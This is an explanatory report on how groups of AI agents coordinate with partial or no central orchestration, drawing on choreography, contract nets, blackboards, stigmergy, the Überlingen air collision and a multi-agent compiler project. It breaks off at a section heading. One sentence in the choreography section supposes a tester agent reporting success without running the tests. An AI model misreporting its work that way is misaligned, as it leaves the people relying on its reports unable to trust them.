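# Groups of AI systems with partial or no central orchestration

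## Two questions about any group of AI systems

When several AI systems work together on a task, one system may direct all the others, or a central system may settle a few matters and leave the rest to the members. There may also be no director, so that the members follow common rules or adjust to what the others have done. Computer scientists met the same range of arrangements when they connected machines in networks, and economists and organisation theorists have long compared markets with hierarchies. The subject has returned because people now run several AI systems at once, each able to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

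### Agents, groups and directing decisions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by repeatedly planning a step, acting through tools and observing the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, does not count a system without this loop as an agent, however capable it is. In an agent that runs on a large language model, the model does the planning. Ordinary software, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions, such as editing a file, and feeds the results back to the model.

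A person can run many copies of the same agent. Each copy has its own context, which is the text it works from, so two copies can have different information and act differently. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

Agents form a group once one of them can affect what another does or knows, even if they never exchange messages. For example, an agent that edits a configuration file affects every agent that later reads it.

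One example will serve throughout: AI agents at work on a single software repository, the shared store that holds a program's source code and the history of changes to it. Suppose the job is to add user accounts to a web application. Anyone who directs the group, whether a person or a machine, has seven kinds of decision to take:

- splitting the work, say into a database change, a login page and a password-reset email
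- assigning each piece to an agent
- ordering the pieces, so that the database change comes before the login page that relies on it
- choosing what information each agent gets
- settling conflicts, as when two agents have rewritten the same function in incompatible ways
- checking the results and combining them into one working program
- stopping, because the work is good enough or the money has run out

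*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994), a survey that draws on computer science, economics and organisation theory, covers splitting, assigning and ordering under slightly different names. It also shows that a group can settle these matters without anyone deciding for the members. Three workers who need the same machine can use it in order of arrival, keep to time slots fixed in advance, or bid for it. They can also ask a manager, which is the only option where someone chooses for them on the spot.

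An orchestrator is a system, either an AI agent or an ordinary program, that makes directing decisions for other systems while they run. Under full orchestration, one orchestrator makes all seven kinds of decision for every member. Under partial orchestration, it makes only some kinds of decision, directs only some members, or directs only some of the time. Non-orchestration means no system makes directing decisions for the group while it runs, though the members may still follow shared rules or adjust to one another. An engineer who only writes the rules before the group runs has designed the group but does not orchestrate it.

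### Orchestration and choreography

The distinction between designing a group and running it is older than language models. In the early 2000s, software engineers were working out how to combine web services, which are programs that offer a function to other programs over a network. They called control from a centre "orchestration" and took the name of its counterpart, "choreography", from dance. Chapman (2002) explained the two terms in *"Orchestration" and "Choreography"*, a message to a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web. Dancers have a choreographer, but during the performance they follow instructions they learned earlier. An orchestra usually has a conductor who controls the music as it happens.

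Peltz (2003), in *Web Services Orchestration and Choreography*, gives the example of a manufacturer's buyer who asks a purchasing program for a set of parts. The program asks three suppliers for quotes in parallel, assembles a proposal and sends it back to the buyer. In the orchestrated version, the purchasing program has a script of every step, including what to do if a supplier cannot deliver, and an engine executes that script. In a choreographed version, the buyer, the purchasing program and each supplier would have a description of only their own part, covering which messages they send and accept and in what order, with no script for the whole purchase. The purchase would go through if they all kept to their parts. Barker et al. write in *Choreographing Web Services* that no one party "truly owns the conversation".

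The two arrangements can coexist, and Peltz describes standards that engineers could use together for this purpose. A company can orchestrate its own services in private and deal with its suppliers by choreography. Whether a group is orchestrated therefore depends on which systems one counts as part of it. Three agents inside one firm may have an orchestrator, while the larger group that includes the agents of the firm's customers has none.

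Choreography also doesn't cover every system without an orchestrator. It requires a pattern of messages that the participants have agreed on or that somebody has written for them. Agents that only react to what they find in a repository have neither such a pattern nor an orchestrator. Writers on AI agents use "orchestration" even more loosely. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), for example, classes collaboration through a shared repository as multi-agent orchestration, whether or not anything directs the agents. In the rest of this report, "orchestration" has its strict sense.

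### Coordination and communication

Members of a group can coordinate without talking, even when no director makes the decisions. Malone and Crowston define coordination as "managing dependencies between activities", so where activities do not depend on one another, there is nothing to coordinate. Communication, the passing of information, is one way to manage some dependencies, but workers who share a machine can also coordinate by using it in order of arrival, without talking.

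The reverse also happens. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent received one feature to build and could not see its partner's. The agents worked in separate copies of the repository but could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

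Khatua and colleagues then took the messaging tool away. Merge conflicts, where two agents have changed the same lines, became more common for most of the models, but the change in success rate was not statistically significant. The agents had been using up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which mostly helped them agree on who would edit which lines. In one case, two agents divided the lines without trouble and still failed, because they never discussed which values their code should use. These models date from 2025, so the percentages may well be out of date, but the distinction does not depend on them, because two agents can exchange many messages without managing the dependency that matters.

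Knowing that other agents are at work may not be enough either. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compares several arrangements of coding agents. In one group of tasks, agents working in parallel had the same 19% pass rate whether or not they were aware of each other.

### Direction and function

We can classify groups of AI systems by asking how much one system directs the others and whether the members do the same job.

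Members have equivalent functions if they could replace one another in the group's work, judged against a stated specification and whatever they are built from. Two coders are equivalent in this sense even while one writes the login page and the other changes the database, provided that either could have taken the other's piece. The agents in CooperBench were equivalent for that reason, although their assignments differed. Members have non-equivalent functions if they do different parts of the work and cannot replace one another under the specification. A coder and a security reviewer may run on the same language model and still count as non-equivalent, if the specification demands a reviewer with its own instructions and without permission to change the code. (There are hard cases, which depend mostly on how one writes the specification.)

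Researchers who build such teams vary both things. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) describes ten ways to run a team of coding agents (four agents by default). They differ in how they split the repository and in who holds the authority to decide. In one, redundant teams compete to build the same specification. In another, two agents work only on the part of the program that users see, and two work only on the part behind it.

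The table below shows how the answers to the two questions combine for the repository. The "scheduler" is an ordinary program that only assigns and orders tasks, so it is a partial orchestrator. The top row shows full orchestration for comparison.

| | Equivalent functions: several interchangeable coders | Non-equivalent functions: a coder, a tester and a security reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Full orchestration (for comparison) | One orchestrator splits the job, hands out every piece, chooses what each coder sees, resolves clashing edits, checks and merges the code, and ends the run. | One orchestrator decides when each specialist works, on what and with which information. It also rules on their disagreements and ends the run. |
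| Partial orchestration | The scheduler gives each free coder the next task. The coders sort out clashing edits, checks and merging among themselves. | The scheduler sends each change to the tester and then to the reviewer. The three specialists settle among themselves whether the change is good enough. |
| Non-orchestration | The coders pick tasks from a shared list and mark the ones they have taken. | Each specialist watches the repository. The tester runs new code, the reviewer reads code that has passed, and the coder responds to the reports they leave there. |

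The columns differ in the kind of dependency a group has to manage. Interchangeable coders mostly compete for the same things. Two may start the same task or edit the same lines, but if one breaks down, another can take over its work. The coder, tester and reviewer depend on one another's output. Malone and Crowston break this relation into three parts: the output must exist before the next activity can start, it must reach that activity, and it must be usable when it arrives. A handoff passes work from one system to another with the information needed to continue it, and it can fail on any of these parts. If the reviewer stops, no other member can take its place. The rows differ in whether a director or the members themselves have to deal with such problems.

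Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a well-documented case of interchangeable coders working without a scheduler. Carlini, who works for Anthropic, set 16 copies of the company's Claude model to write a C compiler, the program that turns C code into something a computer can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a version of the Linux operating system. This single project shows that such a group can finish a large job, but there was no directed group for comparison, so it doesn't show whether one would have done better.

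According to InfoQ (2026), Carlini used no orchestrating agent. Each Claude chose its own next step and claimed a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git, the program that keeps the repository's history, forced the later one to pick another. Although git could turn an agent away, it applied the same first-come rule to every agent and left each to pick its own next task, so the group had no orchestrator for assigning tasks. A program that also ran the tests and rejected failing changes would take over part of the checking, and a group with such a program is better described as partly orchestrated.

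InfoQ also reports that some of the agents took on documentation and others code quality. They were probably still equivalent, since any of them could presumably have gone back to writing the compiler. But their specialization does show that a group may drift from one cell of the table towards another without anyone redesigning it.

### Where such groups existed in mid-2026

Few organisations had set out to build groups of AI systems that work together by August 2026. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents, and concluded that "multi-agent coordination by design is rare". Organisations had several agents but were not connecting them into systems. Coding tools were an exception, since commercial products already ran worker agents under an orchestrator to handle parts of a task in parallel. Some customer-service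 systems also had a routing agent that passed a query to a specialist agent, usually along with the whole conversation. Often only one agent was active at a time.

These were consultations with a selection of firms, so "rare" is not a measured frequency. It is also slightly at odds with the same report's listing of an orchestrator from the software company ServiceNow that coordinates specialised agents across departments. The question is practical because the report also found that agents acting for different people in an organisation may already interact through shared documents, calendars and code. For example, one employee's assistant might move a meeting to free an afternoon, and a colleague's assistant might move it back to protect a deadline. The two assistants would then be a group with no orchestrator, and the two employees might not know that the group exists.

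## What partial orchestration leaves to the members

Partial orchestration includes both a scheduler that only hands out tasks and an orchestrator that leaves its members a single small choice. Describing how far a group is orchestrated therefore requires listing which of the seven directing decisions the centre keeps, for which members, and for how long.

One reason to divide the decisions is that no system in the group has all the relevant information. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) points out that agents working under an orchestrator generally can't see the full task. They are therefore badly placed to split it. But the orchestrator may have few details of what each member can do or what information it holds, and without them it will assign the pieces badly. A designer can respond by leaving each decision to whichever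 system has the relevant information.

### A formal description

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write an agent system as

$$S = (A, E, C, \Omega)$$

Here $A$ is the set of agents and $E$ is the environment they share, such as the repository. $C$ is the communication topology, meaning which agents can message which others. $\Omega$ is the orchestration policy. If there is an orchestrator, the policy specifies how it combines the agents' outputs, whether it can override their decisions, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when the work ends.

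Kim and colleagues built four kinds of group from this description. The groups did better than a single agent on some tasks and worse on others. In the centralised group, an orchestrator breaks up the task, exchanges messages with every worker and monitors progress. In the decentralised group, all the agents can message one another, and they debate for several rounds to reach a consensus. The hybrid group has an orchestrator and some links between workers. In the independent group, the workers don't communicate, and an aggregator joins their outputs at the end.

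$C$ and $\Omega$ can vary separately. Letting workers message each other doesn't give them any decisions to make, so a hybrid group whose workers only swap findings may still be fully orchestrated. A group may also send every message through the centre while its members choose their own tasks.

Kim and colleagues give each policy a name, such as "hierarchical" or "consensus", and don't break it down by decision. To get from full orchestration to its weaker forms, we can treat $\Omega$ as a set of entries $(d, i, t)$, each of which means that an orchestrator takes decision $d$ for member $i$ at time $t$. Let $D$ be the seven kinds of decision, $M$ the members and $T$ the period in which the group runs. Then full orchestration by a single orchestrator is

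$$\Omega = D \times M \times T$$

and non-orchestration is $\Omega = \varnothing$. Partial orchestration is everything in between, and a designer can reach it by cutting any of the three factors. Cutting $D$ down to assigning and ordering gives the scheduler from the repository example. Cutting $M$ gives, for example, an orchestrator that directs the tester and the reviewer while the coders pick their own tasks. Cutting $T$ gives an orchestrator that splits and assigns the job in the first hour and then shuts down.

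The number of decisions the centre keeps is a poor measure of its power, though. A program whose only role is to end the run when the money runs out makes one of the seven decisions, and makes it once, but the members can't undo it even if they all agree.

### How published classifications handle the middle

Researchers more often sort groups by their connections than by their decisions. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of groups of language-model agents, defines a group's orchestration as the network of links between its agents. It distinguishes centralised, distributed and hybrid orchestration, and describes the hybrid kind as combining central strategy with decentralised execution, which seems much like partial orchestration.

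One of Qi and colleagues' examples is AdaptOrch, in which an orchestrator chooses during the task how to connect the agents. This is partial orchestration as long as the orchestrator leaves some other decisions to the agents. Qi and colleagues also include ChatDev and MetaGPT, in which agents play roles in a software company, because standard operating procedures guide the agents. But if people wrote those procedures before the run, the procedures are part of the design and don't make a group partly orchestrated.

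Reid and colleagues' 2025 report, written to help organisations analyse risk, describes four typical settings: a single agent, a central orchestrator with specialised delegates, a "collaborative swarm" whose agents work on one shared goal, and a "distributed autonomous task force" whose agents each have a lasting task of their own. The last two have little or no central control. None of the four covers a group in which the centre keeps only some decisions, though Reid and colleagues call their list non-exhaustive and expect real systems to resemble more than one setting. They separately consider whether people assign the tasks beforehand, a supervising agent hands them out, or the agents select them. This distinction is closer to partial orchestration than the four settings are, because it concerns who makes a particular decision.

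### Bidding for work: the contract net

In a contract net, a computer or agent with a task to hand out invites bids and picks a contractor from the bidders. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, worked it out for networks of computers that share no memory. His main example is a simulated network that maps the vehicle traffic in a large area. Some of its computers, or nodes, have sensors but little processing power. Others can process a lot of data but have no sensors. The processing nodes act as managers and look for sensor nodes to supply them, as follows:

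1. A manager broadcasts an announcement with a brief description of the task and its own position. The announcement also gives the conditions for bidding (the bidder must have a sensor and be in the manager's area), the information a bid must contain, and a deadline.
2. Each sensor node collects announcements from several managers and ranks them by distance, since a nearby manager is easier to communicate with.
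3. Just before the nearest manager's deadline, the sensor node sends a bid with its position and a list of its sensors. In Smith's example, node 42 offers three.
4. The manager chooses a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors, and its award message tells each winner which sensors to use. Node 42 wins a contract for two of its three.

The manager then monitors the work and processes the results. A contractor can split its task and invite bids for the parts, which makes it a manager too.

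The sensor nodes choose a manager that is close by, while the manager chooses sensor nodes that give good coverage. Each node applies its own standard to the messages it receives, so no node has to collect all the information in one place.

Smith describes the negotiation as "a local process that does not involve centralized control". This is true of the network as a whole, because no node manages every task, and a node can manage one contract while working as a contractor on another. Within a single contract, though, the manager defines the task, chooses among the bidders and takes charge of the results. A contract net is therefore partially orchestrated, with many small orchestrators. Each has an $\Omega$ that covers only its own contractors for the length of the contract, and nodes decide for themselves whether to bid.

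Textbooks still teach the method for language-model agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents a version in which each bid gives an estimated completion time, the bidder's confidence and the resources it needs. In the repository, a manager agent might announce the password-reset email as a task and award it to the coder that promises to finish soonest.

These bids are much harder to judge than Smith's. A sensor node either has a certain type of sensor or it doesn't, but *COALESCE* (2025), a proposal for agents that outsource tasks to one another, describes the skills of language-model agents as "often qualitative and probabilistically executed". The same agent may do a task well on one attempt and badly on the next. According to *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026), existing protocols also don't distinguish the abilities an agent claims from those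 somebody has verified. A manager that accepts bids without checking them will tend to choose agents that overrate themselves.

A more basic limit is that the contract net doesn't cover how a manager finds possible contractors, as *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026) points out. This hardly matters for four coders in one repository, but it would matter for agents from different companies that have never been in contact.

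### Volunteering for work: the blackboard

A blackboard is a shared store that every member can read, where the group keeps its partial results or open requests. The design goes back to Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program that Erman and colleagues described in 1980. In this classical design, specialist modules monitored the blackboard and added what they could, but a central control mechanism decided which module would run next.

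Two papers adapt the blackboard architecture to language-model agents but differ in who decides which agents act. In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a main agent posts requests and the other agents decide whether to answer. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025), a control unit, itself a language model, selects which agents act in each round, and those agents decide what to write.

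| Decision | Salemi and colleagues | Han and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the work | Main agent | A planner agent |
| Assigning it | The helpers, by volunteering | Control unit |
| Ordering it | Main agent, by the order of its requests | Control unit |
| Choosing what members are told | Main agent writes the requests; helpers can't see one another's answers | Fixed by design: selected agents read the whole public board |
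| Settling conflicts | Main agent | A conflict-resolver agent names the agents that disagree, and they discuss it |
| Checking and combining | Main agent | A critic agent checks, and a decider agent gives the answer |
| Stopping | Main agent, within ten actions | The decider agent, or a limit of four rounds |

Han and Zhang's control unit has more influence than its two entries suggest, because the decider can end the work only in rounds when the control unit has selected it.

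Salemi and colleagues compared volunteering with assignment, which makes their experiment more useful for judging partial orchestration. The system had to answer a data-science question by writing a program, using data that lay somewhere in a large collection of files. A language model first grouped the files by name. Each group went to a file agent, which studied its files in advance, and one more helper could search the web. When the main agent needed something to answer the question, it posted a request on the blackboard, and each helper judged whether it could contribute. In one case, three of the eight helpers replied, and together they covered all the files the question required.

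For comparison, the researchers built a version with the same main agent and the same kinds of helper, in which the main agent called helpers by name and gave them tasks. They ran both versions with four language models on three sets of questions. These are the average shares of questions solved:

| Language model | Main agent assigns tasks by name | Helpers volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 5.0% | 7.9% |
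| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 27.6% | 31.4% |

Salemi and colleagues found that volunteering did better than the best alternative with every model, by 13% to 57% in relative terms. The absolute gains were two to five percentage points, and the 57% gain was for the weakest model, which went from solving 5% of questions to about 8%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the volunteers also found the right files somewhat more often overall, but on legal questions they did clearly worse than helpers assigned tasks by name.

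Salemi and colleagues explain the gain by self-selection: a helper knows its own files, so it is a better judge than the main agent of whether they are relevant. The results fit this explanation. On the largest collection, 1,556 astronomy files, success with Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 8.5% to 18.0%, and a large collection is where a main agent should find it hardest to know who has what. (With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the rise on the same files was less than half a percentage point.)

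But the blackboard may have done better simply because the group reads more for each question, since every helper considers every request. On a sample of 50 questions, it cost 1.8 times as much per question as the version with assigned tasks, although it took about the same time. Salemi and colleagues did not test a main agent that sent each request to all the helpers and required an answer. Such a test would show how much of the gain comes from letting helpers decline and how much from asking all of them. As it stands, the experiment supports leaving assignment to the members when the centre can't know what they hold and the extra cost is acceptable.

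Han and Zhang tested their blackboard on questions of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. It averaged 81.7%, slightly ahead of the best existing group of agents in the same table (80.6%) and one model reasoning step by step (80.1%). When all the agents ran on the weaker of the two models, the group did worse than that model on its own on both sets of mathematics problems. Han and Zhang didn't compare their control unit with a version in which agents volunteered, so the scores don't show which division of decisions is better.

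Kim and colleagues doubt that blackboards suit language-model agents, because classical blackboards relied on structured messages and these agents use natural language. But both teams had already built working blackboards on which agents wrote in natural language, so the objection doesn't hold in general.

### Direction that ends before the group runs

Centralised training with decentralised execution is a method from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn more reward. Suppose two warehouse robots must pass through a narrow aisle from opposite ends, and the reward depends on how many deliveries they complete in total. Each robot sees only what is near it. If both enter the aisle and get stuck, the reward falls, but neither robot can tell from its own observations whether it should have waited.

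The method solves this by using more information in training than the robots will have at work. Training usually takes place in a simulation, where a program called a critic has access to the full state $s$, including both robots' positions, and to both actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The critic learns to estimate $Q(s, a_1, a_2)$, the reward that the team can expect from that point on. Each robot has a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$, which gives the probability of each action from the robot's own observation $o_i$ alone. In a common version, the training program adjusts the parameters $\theta_i$ of each policy in the direction

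$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\; Q(s, a_1, a_2)\right]$$

An action becomes more likely in proportion to how highly the critic scores it, given what the other robot did at the same time. After many rounds, the robots may have learned a convention, such as that the robot without a load waits. The engineers then remove the critic, and each robot acts on its own policy and observations.

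This group has no orchestrator while it works. In the notation above, $\Omega$ is empty for the whole of $T$, however much control the training program had earlier. Qi and colleagues also classify systems as distributed when their agents have learned decentralised policies.

This independence makes it harder for the robots to adapt when conditions change. Their convention suits the partners and the warehouse they trained with. If the owner adds a third robot that never took part in the training, there is no central scheduler to work out a new convention or give the newcomer a time slot straight away.

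### Hard cases

Most groups share some program or text, and it isn't always obvious whether it directs anything. A practical test is whether any system makes a directing decision during the run that hadn't already been made when the run began.

The aggregator in Kim and colleagues' independent group is a program that joins all the members' outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote. Its designer chose beforehand to include every output, so nothing is left to decide during a run and the group is non-orchestrated. If the program took a majority vote, it would determine which members' answers counted, and this could differ from run to run. The group would then be partly orchestrated, with checking and combining at the centre.

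A group whose agents speak in a fixed order but choose their own roles has no orchestrator either. If agent 3 always follows agent 2, no system decides the order during the run, and the agents themselves settle who does what. The group would have an orchestrator if a moderator could pick the next speaker based on what the group had said so far, as Han and Zhang's control unit does. A program that can skip an agent that has nothing useful to add is already a moderator of this kind.

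A shared prompt written in advance gives every agent the same instruction at the start, for example to run the tests before merging. It can shape the group's behaviour more than a scheduler would, but its author makes no further decisions once the agents begin. The operating procedures that Qi and colleagues count as hybrid orchestration are an example. A shared prompt can still lead to orchestration if it puts one agent in charge of directing the others, or if somebody lets a system rewrite it partway through in response to how the work is going.

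### When two directors disagree

Under partial orchestration, central and local direction can conflict over the same decision. Full orchestration by a single orchestrator avoids this because only one system directs. A group without an orchestrator also avoids it, because its members can disagree only with each other. In the repository, the scheduler might tell a coder to start the login page when the coders have agreed among themselves to leave it until the database change is in. Unless somebody has written a rule about which prevails, each coder has to guess which instruction to follow.

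The best-known case of such a conflict is the collision of a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 near Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002. It killed 71 people, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from the BFU, the German accident investigation agency. The systems involved were conventional automation that followed programmed rules and used no language models, and human pilots flew both aircraft.

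A controller on the ground told crews in that airspace which altitude to fly at. Each aircraft also carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) as a last resort. When two aircraft came dangerously close, the two systems coordinated their instructions, called resolution advisories, so that one crew would climb and the other descend.

That night a lapse in air traffic control had let the two aircraft get onto conflicting paths. The controller noticed late and urgently ordered the Tupolev's crew to "descend Flight Level 350, expedite, I have crossing traffic", according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008). Flight level 350 is about 35,000 feet. The Tupolev's crew began to descend. TCAS then instructed them to climb and the 757's crew to descend.

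The 757's crew obeyed TCAS and reported the manoeuvre to the control centre. According to the investigators' findings, as reported in FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's order and didn't tell him about their own TCAS advisory. So both aircraft descended, and they collided less than a minute later.

Each instruction was reasonable on its own. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed away from the other. If TCAS had issued no advisories and the 757 had held its altitude, the controller's order might also have separated them. The disaster happened because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Paired instructions are only safe when both parties follow them, so once the Tupolev was descending, the 757's correct response to its advisory made things worse.

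The crews had no clear rule to go by. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an article on a commercial aviation blog, describes contradictory guidance, including a pilot's guide to TCAS that called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller came first. The article says the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations civil aviation agency, amended its rules in November 2003 so that a resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction. FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, allows exceptions only for fundamentals such as the danger of hitting the ground.

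In a passage of their report that a pilots' forum reproduces under the heading *Investigation Report May 2004*, the investigators argue against any discretion because a crew that stops to consult the controller may have too little time left to avoid the other aircraft, and because TCAS only makes sense if all crews worldwide comply with it. The crew must therefore obey TCAS at once and report to the controller afterwards. This gives the local system precedence and keeps the centre informed, so that the controller doesn't go on directing an aircraft that has stopped following his instructions.

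A precedence rule for software agents need not favour the local side. TCAS deserves precedence because it has current information about the two aircraft and only seconds remain to use it. But when a scheduler halts a run because the budget is spent, the scheduler has the decisive information, and its decision should override the coders' agreement to finish one more feature. Kim and colleagues' orchestration policy already covers whether the orchestrator can override a member, but a single yes or no for the whole group is too coarse. Controllers, for example, direct crews throughout a flight and lose that authority only while a TCAS advisory lasts. Designers need to settle precedence for each decision that both the centre and the members could take. They can also avoid such overlaps, as on Salemi and colleagues' blackboard, where only a helper decides whether to answer and only the main agent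 decides whether to use the answer.

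## How a group coordinates with no director

Under non-orchestration, no system makes any of the seven directing decisions. The members can't receive conflicting orders, but they have to manage their dependencies on one another themselves. In the repository, the coders have to avoid writing the same function twice, and the reviewer has to find out when something is ready to review.

### What counts as non-orchestration

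Agents can run side by side, and even affect one another, without coordinating. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store for saving named values. Each agent's prompt presented the store as a convenience for that agent's own work and didn't mention the others. In one run, two agents with unrelated problems both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term", so the second entry overwrote the first. The agent that had lost its entry read the other's answer, 77, judged it wrong for its own problem and submitted 52. Information had passed between the two agents, but they were coexisting rather than coordinating, because neither needed anything from the other.

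The remaining two agents did need each other, because each had only half of the numbers for a joint calculation. To test whether the shared store connected them, Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent a private store that looked exactly like the shared one. With the shared store, both agents had submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol. With private stores, they never both submitted the right answer. Researchers can test other groups the same way, by cutting the suspected link and checking whether the joint result gets worse.

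A group can also look undirected when it isn't. In *Instant Software Factories* (2026), agents build software through a shared board. Some agents file problems there, others propose fixes, and others decide which fixes to merge. But a manager agent uses the same board to assign tasks and adjust the other agents' schedules, so the group is at least partly orchestrated, even if no agent messages another directly. A person can also direct a group by stepping in during the run, which a diagram of the software won't show.

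A group can follow rules fixed in advance without being centrally orchestrated. These rules can range from a script of every message in order to just a procedure for how the members will reach a decision.

### Choreography: a script for every message

In a choreography, each member has its own part of an agreed exchange. Suppose a coder, a tester and a reviewer have to get one change into the repository. A programmer can write the whole exchange from a global viewpoint, in the kind of notation that *Reasoning about Choreographic Programs* (2023) describes:

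1. Coder -> Tester: the change
2. Tester -> Reviewer: the test report
3. Reviewer -> Coder: the decision

A compiler then derives a separate program for each member. This step is called projection, and here it gives the following result:

| Step | Coder | Tester | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends the change to the tester | Waits for the change | |
| 2 | | Sends the report to the reviewer | Waits for the report |
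| 3 | Waits for the decision | | Sends the decision to the coder |

Nobody has to tell the reviewer when to start, because its program waits for the report.

Now suppose that three programmers write the parts separately. The coder's programmer assumes that the reviewer must approve a change before the coder sends it for testing. The tester waits for the change, the reviewer waits for the test report, and the coder waits for the reviewer, so all three wait forever. This is a deadlock, which *Mech* (2026) describes as a circular dependency between processes that wait for each other to act.

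In the global notation, nobody can write a wait without the matching message, because each line names both the sender and the receiver, as *A Formal Theory of Choreographic Programming* (2022) explains. The lines also have an order, so the members can always carry out the next one. According to *We Know I Know You Know* (2024), the method's central promise is that participants never get stuck waiting for messages that don't come. *Mech* gives a computer-checked proof of this for choreographies that a compiler can project.

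That condition matters once the exchange has branches. If the tests fail, the tester might send the change straight back to the coder. The reviewer's program would keep waiting for a report because it received no message that the exchange had taken the other branch. The programmer has to add that message, or the compiler has to reject the script.

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) applies the method to language-model agents. Its projection works for every workflow that one can write in its language, so it needs no separate check of this kind. A language model can even write the workflow during a run, and a program then validates and projects it. (A group that works this way has an orchestrator for splitting and ordering the work, though only until the script is ready.)

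The proofs assume that every member performs its step. If the tester's language model never returns an answer, the reviewer waits forever, even though there is no circle of members waiting on each other. *Provable Coordination* leaves handling such calls to future work. A programmer could add a time limit, but would then have to specify what every member does when it expires. The method also does not check what the messages contain, so a tester can follow the choreography and still report success without running the tests. Choreography therefore suits work whose stages people know beforehand, and is of little use when the agents have to discover them.

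### Stigmergy: responding to marks

Stigmergy is coordination through traces that members leave in a shared environment. Biologists first used the term for termites, which build a nest by responding to what other termites have already built. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) sets out four components, following the theorist Francis Heylighen: an agent that acts, a medium that keeps traces, the trace, and a rule that links the trace to later actions. In the repository, the coder's finished change could be a trace, and "test any change that has no test result" could be the tester's rule. Nobody has to message the tester or even know that it exists.

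The pair of agents in Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment shows the sequence in detail. One agent could work out that the digits of 861298 add up to 34, and the other that the digits of 659838 add up to 39. Both had to report the product of the two sums, but neither had the other's number. In the run that the researchers traced:

1. Both agents listed the contents of the store and found it empty.
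2. Each saved its own sum, under the symbol that the task used for it.
3. Each listed the store again and saw a new entry with the symbol it was missing.
4. Each read that entry, multiplied, looked at the store once more and submitted 1326.

Agents needed a second look at the store to see each other's entries. Every prompt included the instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting". When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed it, GPT-6 Astra agents went from reading another agent's entry in 50 of 50 runs to 1 of 50, and the rebuilt version gave the same figures. The agents still looked at the store once, but before their partner had written anything. Some models always wrote down an intermediate result, while others never did. Once an entry was visible, agents read it in 493 of 501 runs.

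Stigmergy can fail because no agent leaves a mark or because no agent checks for marks at the right time. A designer can fix both with a sentence in the prompt. Outdated or wrong marks are harder to deal with, since a mark stays in place after the agent that left it has stopped or changed its plan.

### The C compiler project

Carlini's 16 Claude agents coordinated mainly by stigmergy. They claimed tasks by leaving files in a shared folder. As Carlini describes it, an agent usually claimed the "next most obvious" problem, did the work, merged the other agents' recent changes with its own, uploaded the result and deleted its claim file. A script then started a new session with no memory of the last, so the agents kept notes in the repository on progress and failed approaches. Merge conflicts were frequent, and the agents resolved them themselves.

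Claim files worked well while there were hundreds of failing tests, because each agent could pick a different one. The agents stalled when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. This was one giant task with no separate parts to claim, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini solved the problem by changing the environment. He wrote a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files that the agents' compiler had handled. The agents could work in parallel again because each could find different bugs in different files.

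After two weeks, the compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites Carlini tried and could build well-known programs such as SQLite and Redis. It still used GCC for one early phase of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. The programs it produced ran slower than those GCC produced with all optimisations switched off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

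There was no orchestrating agent, but Carlini did a good deal of directing himself. He assigned agents to work on documentation and code quality, decided how to split the kernel work, and late in the project added an automatic check meant to stop changes that broke existing code. If the check rejected failing changes, as his description suggests, the group was partly orchestrated from then on. The project is good evidence that agents can divide up and claim separable tasks without a director, but much weaker evidence that they can work out how to split a task that isn't already in separate parts.

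### Is a lock a director?

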